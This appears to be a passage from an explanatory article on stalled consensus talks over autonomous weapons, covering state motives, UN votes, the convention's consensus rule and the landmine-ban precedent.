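States also have reasons they don't give. ABC News reports that Russia, the United States and other leading developers want a freer hand to build these weapons. The argument that existing law is enough suits a government that is ahead, and campaigners would say that Gaza has disproved it. The Lieber Institute itself notes that human judgment can become a formality when officers have 20 seconds for each target.

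Ideology is a poor predictor of which side states took. Two elected governments sided with Russia against the majority, for similar stated reasons. North Korea fits the claim somewhat better, since in 2024 it joined Russia and Belarus as the only states to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons. But North Korea did not help block the Geneva outcome, and it has strong military reasons to want cheap drones.

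The talks are also a poor measure of what most governments would accept, because the convention works by consensus and any member can block a decision. If each of the 128 members had only a 1% chance of objecting, there would still be a 72% chance that at least one did. The group of government experts on these weapons did reach consensus earlier, adopting its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, a campaigner said that the United States and Russia had watered down a text on the weapons' potential for harm that same month.

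Some observers want willing states to negotiate outside the convention. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and more than 160 states eventually joined that ban, though not the United States, Russia or China. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five democracies on or near Russia's border (Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving. These governments had become more afraid of an invasion, though the price of landmines had not changed.
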